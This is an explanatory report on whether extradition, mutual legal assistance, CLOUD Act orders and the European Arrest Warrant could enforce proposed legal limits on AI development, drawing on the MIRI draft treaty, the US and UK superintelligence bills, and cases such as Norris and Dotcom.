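# What cross-border law enforcement cooperation predicts about enforcing limits on AI development

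## What would have to be enforced across borders if AI development were limited?

Cross-border law enforcement cooperation consists of the treaties, agencies and working habits that states use to help one another pursue suspects, evidence and money abroad. In extradition, its oldest branch, one state formally hands over to another a person wanted for trial or punishment. Through mutual legal assistance (MLA), one state gathers evidence or freezes assets at another's request. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty also open to states outside Europe, covers cybercrime and electronic evidence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well states meet them.

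Governments built their arrangements for cross-border law enforcement to deal with fraud, drug trafficking, hacking and terrorism. Since 2025, researchers and legislators have drafted legal limits on AI development. Enforcing them would involve the long-standing problem that the offender and the evidence may be in another country. An AI limit, in the broad sense, is any legal restriction on the scale of training, AI chips, AI research or the capabilities of the systems that developers may build. Whether states should adopt such a limit is a separate question from whether they could enforce it.

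### What a limit would restrict

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. In a training run, software passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs roughly a quadrillion (10^15) per second, and large developers connect thousands of such chips and run them for weeks or months. The trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training did.

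In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody can measure in advance how close a training run will come to that, so the draft regulates the size of the run. Developers need no permission below 10^22 FLOP, need approval and must accept monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and may not train at all above 10^24.

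The upper threshold is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP by the drafters' figures, so repeating either training run would be illegal under the draft. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but the draft also bans post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP.

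Enforcing a limit on FLOP requires a way to count them, and the draft relies on hardware for this. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The treaty would therefore track new chips from the factory and require states to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns.

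Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A cluster just under the limit is therefore nearly useless for a banned run unless its owner can combine it with many others. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little more than three weeks and would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price.

The possibility of combining small clusters is one reason the draft also restricts research. The restricted fields include training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would dramatically cut the compute needed for superintelligence. Each of these would let smaller, less visible clusters do what once took a large one. A researcher could break these restrictions working only at a whiteboard, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations, whereas its training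 limits rely on counting chips.

The thresholds would also have to change over time. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable every year as algorithms and data improve. Their treaty lets a technical body revise the FLOP limits, subject to a veto by the leading states, and lets that body's director change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. This seems sensible for monitoring, but it is awkward for criminal law because a court, and any foreign court asked to help, has to know what the limit was on the day of the offence.

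### Who could break it

In nuclear arms control, the suspected violator is usually a government, since hardly anyone else can enrich uranium on the necessary scale. But private companies train most of the leading AI models, and many firms and some individuals can afford $30 million of chips. A violator could be a company that finishes a training run through a foreign subsidiary, a cloud customer who splits a run among several accounts, a trader who resells chips to a buyer on a prohibited list, or an engineer who publishes a restricted method. Governments could also violate the limits by running a secret project or tolerating a private one.

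The draft treaty deals with private violators mainly through national law. Each member promises not to permit banned training within its jurisdiction and must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions. This works as long as the violator stays in the country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. If they are even roughly right, a limit enforced only within national borders does little more than delay the outcome it is meant to prevent.

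### Two national bills

No state has adopted the MIRI draft, but in September 2026 two bills reached national legislatures that would make some AI development a serious crime.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on September 23. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill covers two kinds of system: one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the MIRI ceiling, until a new Department of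 Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has its rules in place. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individual violators would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The broadest part of the bill concerns "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first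 on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research, so on their account the ban would cover products already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and critical of the bill, but the point follows from the wording. A ban on possession is easier to enforce when only a few laboratories hold the forbidden item. If freely downloadable models turned out to have one of the six traits, a very large number of people would be breaking the law on the first day, most of them outside the United States.

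The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse then. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

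ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, developed Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on September 8. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government has declined to back it but is looking at narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

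Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal, a system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on human performance or FLOP. Developing such a system, whether intentionally or recklessly, would be an offence. So would automated AI research and development, if intentional, even when no superintelligence results. Both offences would carry a prison term of up to life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and possibly a further daily fine while the offence continues. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the weights, training data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction.

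The three texts set different limits. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would violate the MIRI treaty but fall below the threshold for the American pause. Under the British bill, its legality would depend on what the resulting system could do. Extradition commonly requires dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both states, so these differences could determine whether a suspect is extradited.

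### Where the law reaches and where the police stop

International law distinguishes sharply between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after a French steamer struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to people and events outside their territory, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. In practice, that usually means the other state must consent.

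Later practice has somewhat narrowed states' freedom to legislate. A state normally points to some link with the conduct, such as the offender's nationality, effects on its own territory or a threat to its security. A state that outlawed superintelligence could plausibly claim all of these links. The ban on policing in another state's territory has stayed firm. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina, although few people doubted that Eichmann should stand trial. Israel still tried him, so the rule does not always protect the suspect. But a state could hardly rely on abduction to enforce an AI limit routinely.

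The British bill claims much less jurisdiction over conduct abroad than international law allows. ControlAI's text creates an offence only where a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Someone abroad who directs or materially influences work in Britain counts as acting there, so a chief executive in another country could be guilty of an offence because of work done in a London office. A company that moved its staff, servers and management abroad would commit no offence, and neither would a British citizen who went to work for it. If the executives stayed in London and made decisions there, a court might still find that enough of the organisational steps took place in Britain.

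US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The summary by Sanders and Casar addresses AI development abroad through foreign policy, including international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls, which are national rules that require permission to send listed goods to certain countries or users.

### The four targets of enforcement

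Suppose the director of a British AI company approves a banned training run in Manchester and, when inspectors begin asking questions, flies to another country with a copy of the weights. The logs of the run are with a cloud provider in a third country, and the company's money is in a fourth. British law covers what happened in Manchester, but the British police cannot act on their own in the other three countries.

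To put the director on trial, Britain would need extradition or a treaty requiring the country of refuge to either extradite the director or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

Investigators would obtain the logs through MLA and, between its members, the Budapest Convention, whose rules on electronic evidence cover other offences as well as cybercrime. Evidence has to travel in both directions, but the British bill lets officials use information obtained through its monitoring and inspection powers only to carry out functions under the bill or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. Read literally, that leaves little room for passing a file to an American prosecutor pursuing an American offence, although the bill's emergency plans must include arrangements for sharing information with close allies.

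Equipment and money are easier to control before an offence than after it. Export controls can keep chips from a buyer. Governments can also enlist gatekeepers, private firms that control access to something violators need, as they have long done with banks. Under the British bill, designated compute suppliers would keep a register of their customers, the amounts supplied and the known purposes, and every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspected offence. Once the chips or funds are abroad, Britain would have to ask through MLA for them to be frozen or confiscated. A foreign court could have the director's copy of the weights destroyed, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

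Preventive tools matter more here than for most crimes because extradition and mutual legal assistance begin after somebody has noticed a violation, and a thousand chips can complete a banned training run in about three weeks. A conviction years later might deter the next company, but it would not undo the training.

The government of the country where the director has settled may see no reason to help or may want the weights for itself, and a warrant cannot compel it. The nearest model is the FATF, which reviews whether states have adequate laws and institutions against illicit finance and publicly lists those that fall short, with a grey list for states under increased monitoring and a black list for high-risk ones. AI has no counterpart so far. The British bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty with measures to induce outsiders to join, and the American bill would have the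 new department work with the State Department to pursue agreements. The MIRI draft goes further and allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force. But it does not oblige members to enforce the ban on states that stay out, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

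## Can a person accused of breaking an AI limit be extradited?

International law generally requires a state to hand over a suspect only if the state has agreed to do so by treaty. Most of these treaties are between two countries. Without a treaty, a government may still surrender someone if its own law allows it, but it can also decline. The United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries, but not with China or Russia.

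Older extradition treaties cover only the crimes they list, and lists written decades ago do not include training a forbidden AI model. Newer treaties cover any conduct that both countries punish with at least a year in prison. The penalties in the two AI bills are well above that minimum. The UN convention against organised crime, which almost every state has joined, can also provide a legal basis for extradition when a group of three or more people commits a serious crime for profit. An AI company could fit that description, but the convention still requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

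### From arrest to surrender

A country that has traced a suspect abroad often asks first for a provisional arrest, because a full extradition request takes weeks to prepare and the suspect may leave. Local police make the arrest on the basis of a short message, and the requesting country then has a limited time, often 40 to 60 days, to send the full request. If it misses the deadline, the suspect can go free.

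An extradition request passes between foreign or justice ministries. It contains the arrest warrant, the text of the law and an account of what the suspect allegedly did. Some countries, including the United States, also require enough evidence to justify a trial. For an AI offence, prosecutors would have to explain to a foreign judge what the suspect trained, on how many chips, and why this was illegal at the time.

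A court then decides whether the suspect is eligible for surrender, but does not decide guilt. If the suspect is eligible, a minister in many countries makes the final decision and may consider matters that judges do not, such as relations with the requesting state. The suspect can usually appeal the court's ruling and later challenge the minister's decision, so one case may go through the same courts twice. Officers from the requesting state collect the suspect only after the last challenge fails. A suspect who consents to surrender can skip most of these steps.

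### Red notices

If nobody knows where the suspect is, the requesting state can ask Interpol, the organisation through which police forces in 196 countries exchange information, to issue a red notice. The notice asks police everywhere to find the person and hold them until an extradition request arrives. Each country decides what legal force to give a red notice, although newspapers often call it an international arrest warrant. Police in some countries arrest people on the notice alone, but American police are not allowed to.

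Interpol issues more than 10,000 red notices a year. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political matters, yet governments have repeatedly used the notices against exiles and critics. In November 2018 Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received asylum in Australia, when he landed in Bangkok. Bahrain had obtained a red notice against him, contrary to Interpol's policy on refugees. Interpol cancelled it within days, but Bahrain asked for his extradition and Thailand held him for more than two months. An Interpol task force now reviews notices before publication, and people can ask an independent commission to delete them.

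A notice for an AI offence would probably pass this review if it were based on an ordinary criminal charge. Police in a country that rejected the limit could ignore the notice, but a researcher named in it would still risk arrest when travelling to a conference abroad.

### Grounds for refusal

Many states, including France, Germany, Brazil, China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens, or do so only in narrow circumstances. Britain and the United States generally extradite theirs. A state that refuses can often prosecute the citizen itself if its law covers what the person did abroad.

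The political offence exception dates from the nineteenth century, when liberal governments did not want to return failed revolutionaries to the rulers they had fought. It protects people accused of treason, sedition or espionage, and sometimes people who committed ordinary crimes as part of a political struggle. Later treaties have narrowed it, especially for terrorism. The British bill defines superintelligence by its danger to national security, so a defence lawyer could argue that the offence is a crime against the state, even though training a model for profit looks nothing like sedition. The argument seems weak for a company director and somewhat stronger for an activist who publishes a forbidden method to protest the ban.

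Under the rule of speciality, the requesting state may try the suspect only for the offences covered by the surrender, unless the surrendering state agrees to more. This stops governments from requesting someone for fraud and then prosecuting them for dissent. It would also mean that a prosecutor who discovered, after the suspect arrived, that a second training run had broken the limit would need the surrendering state's consent to add that charge.

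Courts and ministers can refuse extradition on human rights grounds even when every other condition is met. In *Soering* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia, where he faced years on death row. European states now demand assurances against the death penalty. In 2012 the British Home Secretary refused to extradite Gary McKinnon, who had hacked into US military and NASA computers, because of the risk that he would kill himself. A life sentence with no prospect of release can also be an obstacle, so some courts would probably want an assurance that Britain would eventually review a life sentence for an AI offence.

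### Norris and the test for dual criminality

Ian Norris had been chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British maker of carbon products. American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices between 1989 and 2000 and of obstructing the investigation that followed. Price-fixing had been a crime in the United States for about a century, but Britain made it one only in 2003. The prosecution therefore argued that a secret cartel amounted to conspiracy to defraud, a much older English offence, and in 2007 the High Court in London agreed.

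The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that ruling in *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008). It held that price-fixing had not been a crime in England at the time unless it involved an aggravating element, such as dishonesty or deception, so Norris could not be extradited to the United States on the cartel charge.

The Lords also settled that an English judge should ask whether the conduct described in the request would have been a crime if it had happened in England. The offences' names and technical elements need not match. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice does not require a perfect match between offences. This conduct test helps the requesting state, but Norris still defeated the main charge because the conduct itself had been lawful in England.

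Norris won only in part, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *House of Lords Hands Norris a Victory in Extradition Battle* (2008), because the obstruction charges survived. Another law firm, WilmerHale, concluded in *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008) that someone might be extraditable for covering up conduct that was not itself extraditable. Britain surrendered Norris in 2010. The rule of speciality kept the price-fixing charge out of his trial in Philadelphia, where a jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

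An AI limit would face the same difficulty with dates. England could not extradite a developer for a model trained in 2027 if its own ban took effect in 2028. Australia, by contrast, applies the law in force on the day it receives the request. Gaps of this kind would appear if countries adopted a limit in different years, or if a treaty changed its thresholds every few months and its members did not all update their criminal law together.

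### How surrender works inside the European Union

Extradition is much faster among states that trust one another's courts. Since 2004, EU members have used the European Arrest Warrant (EAW), which one country's judicial authority issues and another's carries out. Ministers have no say in the decision. A state may not refuse only because the suspect is its citizen, although it can insist that the person return home to serve any sentence. For 32 categories of offence, the court carrying out the warrant does not check whether the conduct is also a crime in its own country (dual criminality), provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state.

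The European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025) gives the figures for 2023, which are incomplete because not every state answered every question.

| European Arrest Warrants in 2023 | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Warrants issued | 14,071 |
| People arrested | 7,555 |
| People surrendered, as counted by the states handing them over | 4,367 |
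| Average time from arrest to decision, with consent | 20 days |
| Average time from arrest to decision, without consent | 60 days |
| Refusals | 1,054 |

There were only about half as many arrests as warrants, which suggests that the most common obstacle is failing to find the person. The longer record looks similar. *The European arrest warrant*, a European Parliament briefing by Immenkamp and Baltikauskaite, reports that member states issued 231,005 warrants and surrendered 69,688 people between 2005 and 2022, or about three surrenders for every ten warrants.

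States refused surrender about once for every seven proceedings that began in 2023. In 408 of those refusals, however, the state holding a convicted person took over the sentence, so the person did not escape punishment. Only 54 refusals were based on a lack of dual criminality and 39 on fundamental rights. In 2024, a larger share of arrests led to surrender, and refusals on fundamental rights grounds rose, according to the European Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information on the practical operation* (2026).

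Times vary widely between countries. Contested cases took 20 days in Romania and 160 in Ireland. The average for contested cases has also risen from the 45 days that the European e-Justice Portal gives for 2018. Some governments have never fully accepted the rules. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) referred Czechia and Hungary to the Court of Justice over their EAW laws. In November it also referred Austria, whose law still makes courts refuse warrants for Austrian citizens, according to AiSeek's *Commission refers Austria to EU court over EAW refusals for Austrian nationals* (2026), a machine-written summary of the decision.

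No international body publishes comparable figures for extradition worldwide. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because governments seldom send requests that they expect to fail. The best comparison is with the EU before the European Arrest Warrant. In 2005 the Commission estimated that the warrant had cut the average time from more than nine months to 43 days. The earlier figure was for extradition between neighbouring democracies with long-standing treaties.

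AI offences would not automatically benefit from the speed of the European Arrest Warrant (EAW), which waives the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries for 32 categories of offence. These include computer-related crime, but training a model on a company's own chips involves no hacking. EU governments could add a category for AI offences by unanimous decision. Until they did, a court could refuse a warrant if its own country had no matching crime. Britain has left the EAW and now uses a similar agreement with the EU, which lets member states refuse to surrender their own nationals. Germany and France have both taken up that option.

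### Kim Dotcom's fourteen years

Kim Dotcom, a German-born resident of New Zealand, founded the file-sharing site Megaupload. American prosecutors allege that he and his partners designed it to profit from pirated films and music, that it took in more than $175 million, and that it cost copyright owners over $500 million. New Zealand police raided his Auckland mansion in January 2012, and the United States requested his extradition that year. He was still in New Zealand in mid-2026, when the court's account ends.

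The New Zealand Court of Appeal's judgment in *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026) sets out the history of the case. A district court found Kim Dotcom eligible for surrender in 2015. He appealed through three higher courts, and in 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that he could face trial on 12 of the 13 charges. The decision then passed to the Minister of Justice, who ordered his surrender in August 2024. Dotcom challenged the order and lost, first in the High Court in September 2025 and then in the Court of Appeal on July 1, 2026. *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand* (Pal, 2026) reported that day that he was still on bail. He has since asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, and the case page for *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026) showed no decision by mid-August.

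Some of the early litigation was about dual criminality. In 2017 the High Court held that this kind of online copyright infringement was not a crime in New Zealand, but that Dotcom was still eligible for extradition because the alleged conduct amounted to fraud. That kind of argument had failed in *Norris*, but it succeeded here because prosecutors alleged deception as well as an unlawful business. The higher courts later took a broader view of the copyright offence.

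The recent dispute has been about punishment. An American expert told the minister that Dotcom could expect between 30 and 150 years in prison in the United States. The minister put the likely sentence for equivalent offences in New Zealand at 12 to 15 years. He accepted that Dotcom, then 50, would probably die in an American prison, but noted that compassionate release or clemency was possible. He ordered the surrender anyway, given the scale of the alleged fraud.

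Two of Dotcom's associates, Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk, offered in 2022 to plead guilty to equivalent offences in New Zealand and to help the American prosecution. The United States dropped its extradition requests, and a New Zealand judge sentenced each of them to about two and a half years in prison. They also agreed to hand over computers that police had seized in 2012, which American investigators had been unable to analyse because of lawsuits and encryption. Another associate, Andrus Nomm, whom Dutch police had arrested, agreed to go to America and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. All the convictions in the case so far have come from guilty pleas, and none from a contested extradition.

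Dotcom fought extradition for more than a decade, even though New Zealand is a close American ally with capable courts and its government wanted to surrender him. Few defendants could afford to litigate for that long, but the head of an AI company probably could. Police raided Dotcom's house several months before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, won its competition in 2012. If a suspect delayed extradition for as long today, the model in the indictment might be obsolete by the time of the trial.

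American authorities took Megaupload offline in January 2012 by seizing its domain names. Losing this infrastructure ended the alleged offence almost at once, but extradition has yet to bring the site's founder to trial.

### A researcher charged under the British bill

Suppose a researcher at a London laboratory improves a model's ability to design biological weapons on its own, and skips the data filtering that British regulations require. The model is far from superintelligent. The researcher leaves the country before inspectors notice, and Britain charges the researcher with recklessly facilitating the development of superintelligence.

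ControlAI's text makes this charge fairly easy to bring. A person is reckless if they run a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The bill presumes a substantial risk when the work is materially connected with an improvement in a "precursor skill", and it requires the government to designate at least four: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Failing to take the required precautions establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A foreign court would consider whether the facts in the request amounted to a crime under its own law, without applying these presumptions.

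**The researcher is in a state with a law like the American bill.** The two definitions of superintelligence look very different, but the summary by Sanders and Casar lists "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way a system might disempower humanity. A court applying the conduct test would substitute its own government for the British one, which would remove much of the difference. The definitions hardly matter here anyway, because nobody alleges that the model was superintelligent. The court would have to decide whether its own law punishes the earlier steps, which depends on what the researcher did.

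| Facts alleged in the British request | Possible offence under an American-style law | Dual criminality |
|---|---|---|
| Built a model able to design biological weapons | Developing a system with a "precursor characteristic" | Probably satisfied |
| Knowingly worked on a run above 10^25 FLOP that improved cyberattack skills | Breaking the pause on large systems, if still in force | Probably satisfied |
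| Published a method that improved other developers' models | Perhaps none, because the researcher built no system | Doubtful |
| Improved a dangerous skill through carelessness | Depends on whether the law requires intent | Doubtful |

The real mismatch between the bills is in the last two rows. The British offence covers both building and helping, whether done intentionally or carelessly. The summary of the American bill lists penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and an attempt normally requires intent. British prosecutors would therefore do well to include every fact showing that the researcher knew what the model could do, even though British law does not require them to prove it.

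**The researcher is in a state with no AI offence.** The AI charge fails here for the same reason as the cartel charge against Norris. Improving a model is lawful in that state, and calling the work reckless does not change that. Britain would need another charge that fits the facts. If the researcher took the laboratory's weights without permission, lied to a cloud provider to get more computing time or destroyed records after a criminal investigation had begun, the other state might well have a matching offence. Britain could then obtain surrender on that charge, but the speciality rule would normally prevent it from adding the AI offence afterwards. The British bill's offence of concealing information carries at most two years in prison, far less than the main offence.

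**The researcher has gone home to a country that does not surrender its nationals.** The extradition request fails however closely the two countries' laws match. The home state could prosecute instead, but only if its law covers what citizens do abroad. If it had copied the British bill, including its territorial limits, its prosecutors could not bring a case over work done entirely in London. The researcher could then avoid trial by staying home, even though both countries had banned the conduct in identical terms.

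## Can investigators get evidence from abroad in time?

Prosecutors in any country that tries a developer will have to prove that the illegal training run happened. If the developer rented chips from a cloud company, the company's billing records show who paid, when the work started and roughly how much computing the customer bought. The training logs, which the developer's software writes during the run, show what the chips were doing. The logs and the model's weights are often stored in the same cloud account.

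Police cannot simply order a foreign company to hand these over. Google, for instance, is not legally obliged to comply with a Canadian court order because it is based in California, as the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) explains. Police forces can share a good deal informally, and the UK government's *Request for mutual legal assistance in criminal matters* (2022), a guide for foreign authorities, reserves MLA mainly for material they cannot share this way, particularly material that can only be obtained by compulsion. A customer's files at a cloud company normally fall into that category.

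### How a request travels

Take the director who approved a banned run in Manchester and then left the country, and suppose the logs are with an American cloud company. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), a survey of about 40 states by the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, sets out the usual stages of a request. In this case they would be:

1. A British prosecutor drafts a request that describes the suspected offence, the account and the records wanted.
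2. Britain's central authority, the office that handles such requests for the whole country, checks the draft and sends it to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.
3. That office checks the request against American law and passes it to a prosecutor.
4. The prosecutor applies to a court, which issues an order if the request meets the legal standard.
5. Investigators serve the order on the cloud company, which collects the data.
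6. American officials compare the data with the request and send it back to Britain through the same offices.

If the request is incomplete, it goes back to Britain for correction and then rejoins the queue.

The American office is the main bottleneck because American companies hold so much of the world's data. The Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says the office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and warns of longer response times. Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024) quotes former department lawyers as saying that the backlog kept growing even in better times.

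### Where requests stall or fail

Many of the difficulties reported in the Council of Europe's survey are mundane. Translations are slow, expensive and often poor. Requests arrive incomplete or are far too broad, and some countries never confirm receipt. Officials who know the procedure may not understand the technology.

Armenia and Belgium described a more serious problem, in which a foreign authority would not help without a formal request, but the request had to contain facts that only that authority could supply. AI cases seem especially prone to this. An American court will not order a company to disclose the contents of an account without good reason to believe that they include evidence of a crime. If a developer splits a run among several accounts, each may look like an ordinary customer's, and the British prosecutor would need the logs to show otherwise.

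States can also refuse to help. Several require dual criminality for evidence as well as for extradition, so a country without an AI offence could decline to search an account. Many refuse if helping would harm their security or other essential interests. Australian law requires the Attorney-General to refuse any request that, in the Attorney-General's opinion, would prejudice the national interest. A government that saw its leading AI company as a strategic asset could use a similar clause to refuse without addressing the merits of the case.

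Six of the states surveyed, including Italy and Switzerland, reported that data is sometimes gone by the time anyone looks for it. The Budapest Convention lets investigators ask for data to be preserved while they prepare a full request, but they have to ask before the customer deletes it.

### How long it takes

The United States took an average of about ten months to fulfil a request, and considerably longer in some cases, according to a review group that President Obama appointed in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. This is the best-known figure, and it is recounted by the R Street Institute (2018), an American think tank. A year later the Council of Europe's committee concluded that six to 24 months appeared to be the norm. That range came from complaints about delays by officials in ten countries and is not a measured average. Most of the states surveyed could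 not say how many requests they sent.

The few newer figures are no better. *Australia fast tracks access to US user data* (Information Age, 2025) reports Australia's Department of Home Affairs as saying that the traditional route regularly took more than twelve months. European Union members get evidence from each other faster. Since 2017 most have used the European Investigation Order, which normally gives the receiving state 30 days to accept a request and another 90 to carry it out.

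Urgent cases can move faster than the averages suggest. After gunmen killed two French prison officers in May 2024 to free the drug trafficker Mohamed Amra, the American office carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts. Police arrested Amra in Romania nine months after the escape. But requests about an AI offence would have to compete for priority with requests about murders and terrorist attacks.

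Investigators often avoid mutual legal assistance (MLA). The Council of Europe's survey suggests that police forces exchange information informally 10 to 50 times as often as states formally request it. Investigators also drop many cases because a request would take too much work.

### Orders that go straight to American companies

American law used to make the queue almost unavoidable. With few exceptions, it forbids American providers to disclose the contents of a user's account without an order from an American court. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a paper from a Washington think tank, notes that this applied even when the crime, the victim and the user were all in Britain. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the US government to lift this ban through agreements with countries that meet standards on human rights and the rule of law. An agreement with Britain took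 effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. These were the only two in November 2025, though the US had opened talks with Canada and the EU.

Under the British agreement, a judge in Britain can order an American company to produce stored data. A Home Office unit reviews the order and sends it to the company, which by default has seven days to comply, according to Lawyer Monthly. The company then sends the data directly to the British authorities. American officials do not approve the order in advance, but if the company objects, they can decide that the agreement does not apply.

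For an AI limit, the agreement's most important provision is the one defining which offences it covers. An offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years under the law of the country issuing the order, according to the Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019). Unlike in extradition, the conduct does not have to be a crime in the other country, so Britain could seek training logs from an American company even if the United States had no AI limit. The main offences in the British AI bill easily qualify, but concealing information does not, because its maximum sentence is two years.

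Britain has used its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States heavily, but hardly ever for stored data. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) cites a Justice Department report to Congress showing that Britain had issued 20,142 requests by October 2024. Of these, 20,105 were made under its surveillance law, mostly for wiretaps. Only 37 were production orders for stored data, the kind of evidence prosecutors in an AI case would mainly need. Britain also kept sending mutual legal assistance requests at the same rate as before. The United States made just 63 requests to British providers, some of which hesitated because they feared breaking British data protection law.

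Australia's experience is a little more encouraging. Its Home Affairs department reported that data had come back in as little as three days, but gave no average. Australian agencies had issued 107 orders under the agreement by September 2025. In the year before they began using it, they made 12,827 requests by other routes to just four American companies.

### Which AI records an order could reach

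Nobody drafted the British agreement with AI training in mind, but its definitions are broad. They cover data that a company stores or processes for a user if the company offers storage or processing to the public, as commercial cloud providers do.

| Record | Could Britain get it from an American company under the agreement? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and session times | Yes, and for any crime if it asks for nothing else |
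| Training logs and weights in a rented cloud account | Yes, unless an American person or company uses or controls the account |
| Logs and weights on the developer's own servers | No, because the developer is not storing them for a customer |
| A list of everyone renting more than 1,000 chips | Probably not, because orders for data must target specific accounts |

The agreement is severely limited because a British order may not target an American citizen or permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States or anyone located there. Britain therefore can't use it to target the American laboratories that train many of the leading models. If the Manchester director fled to the United States and kept using the company's account, the agreement would no longer cover the account and Britain would have to return to MLA.

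Other clauses would hinder a coalition enforcing a shared limit. Britain cannot issue an order on behalf of another government, and it needs American consent before passing the data to a third country. It also needs American permission to use the data as evidence in a case that raises free speech concerns for the United States, as a prosecution for publishing a restricted training method almost certainly would.

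The agreement also cannot force a company to comply. It removes the American prohibition, and any duty to comply comes from British law alone. A large cloud company with offices and customers in Britain would probably comply, but a small company with neither might not.

### The European Union's ten-day deadline

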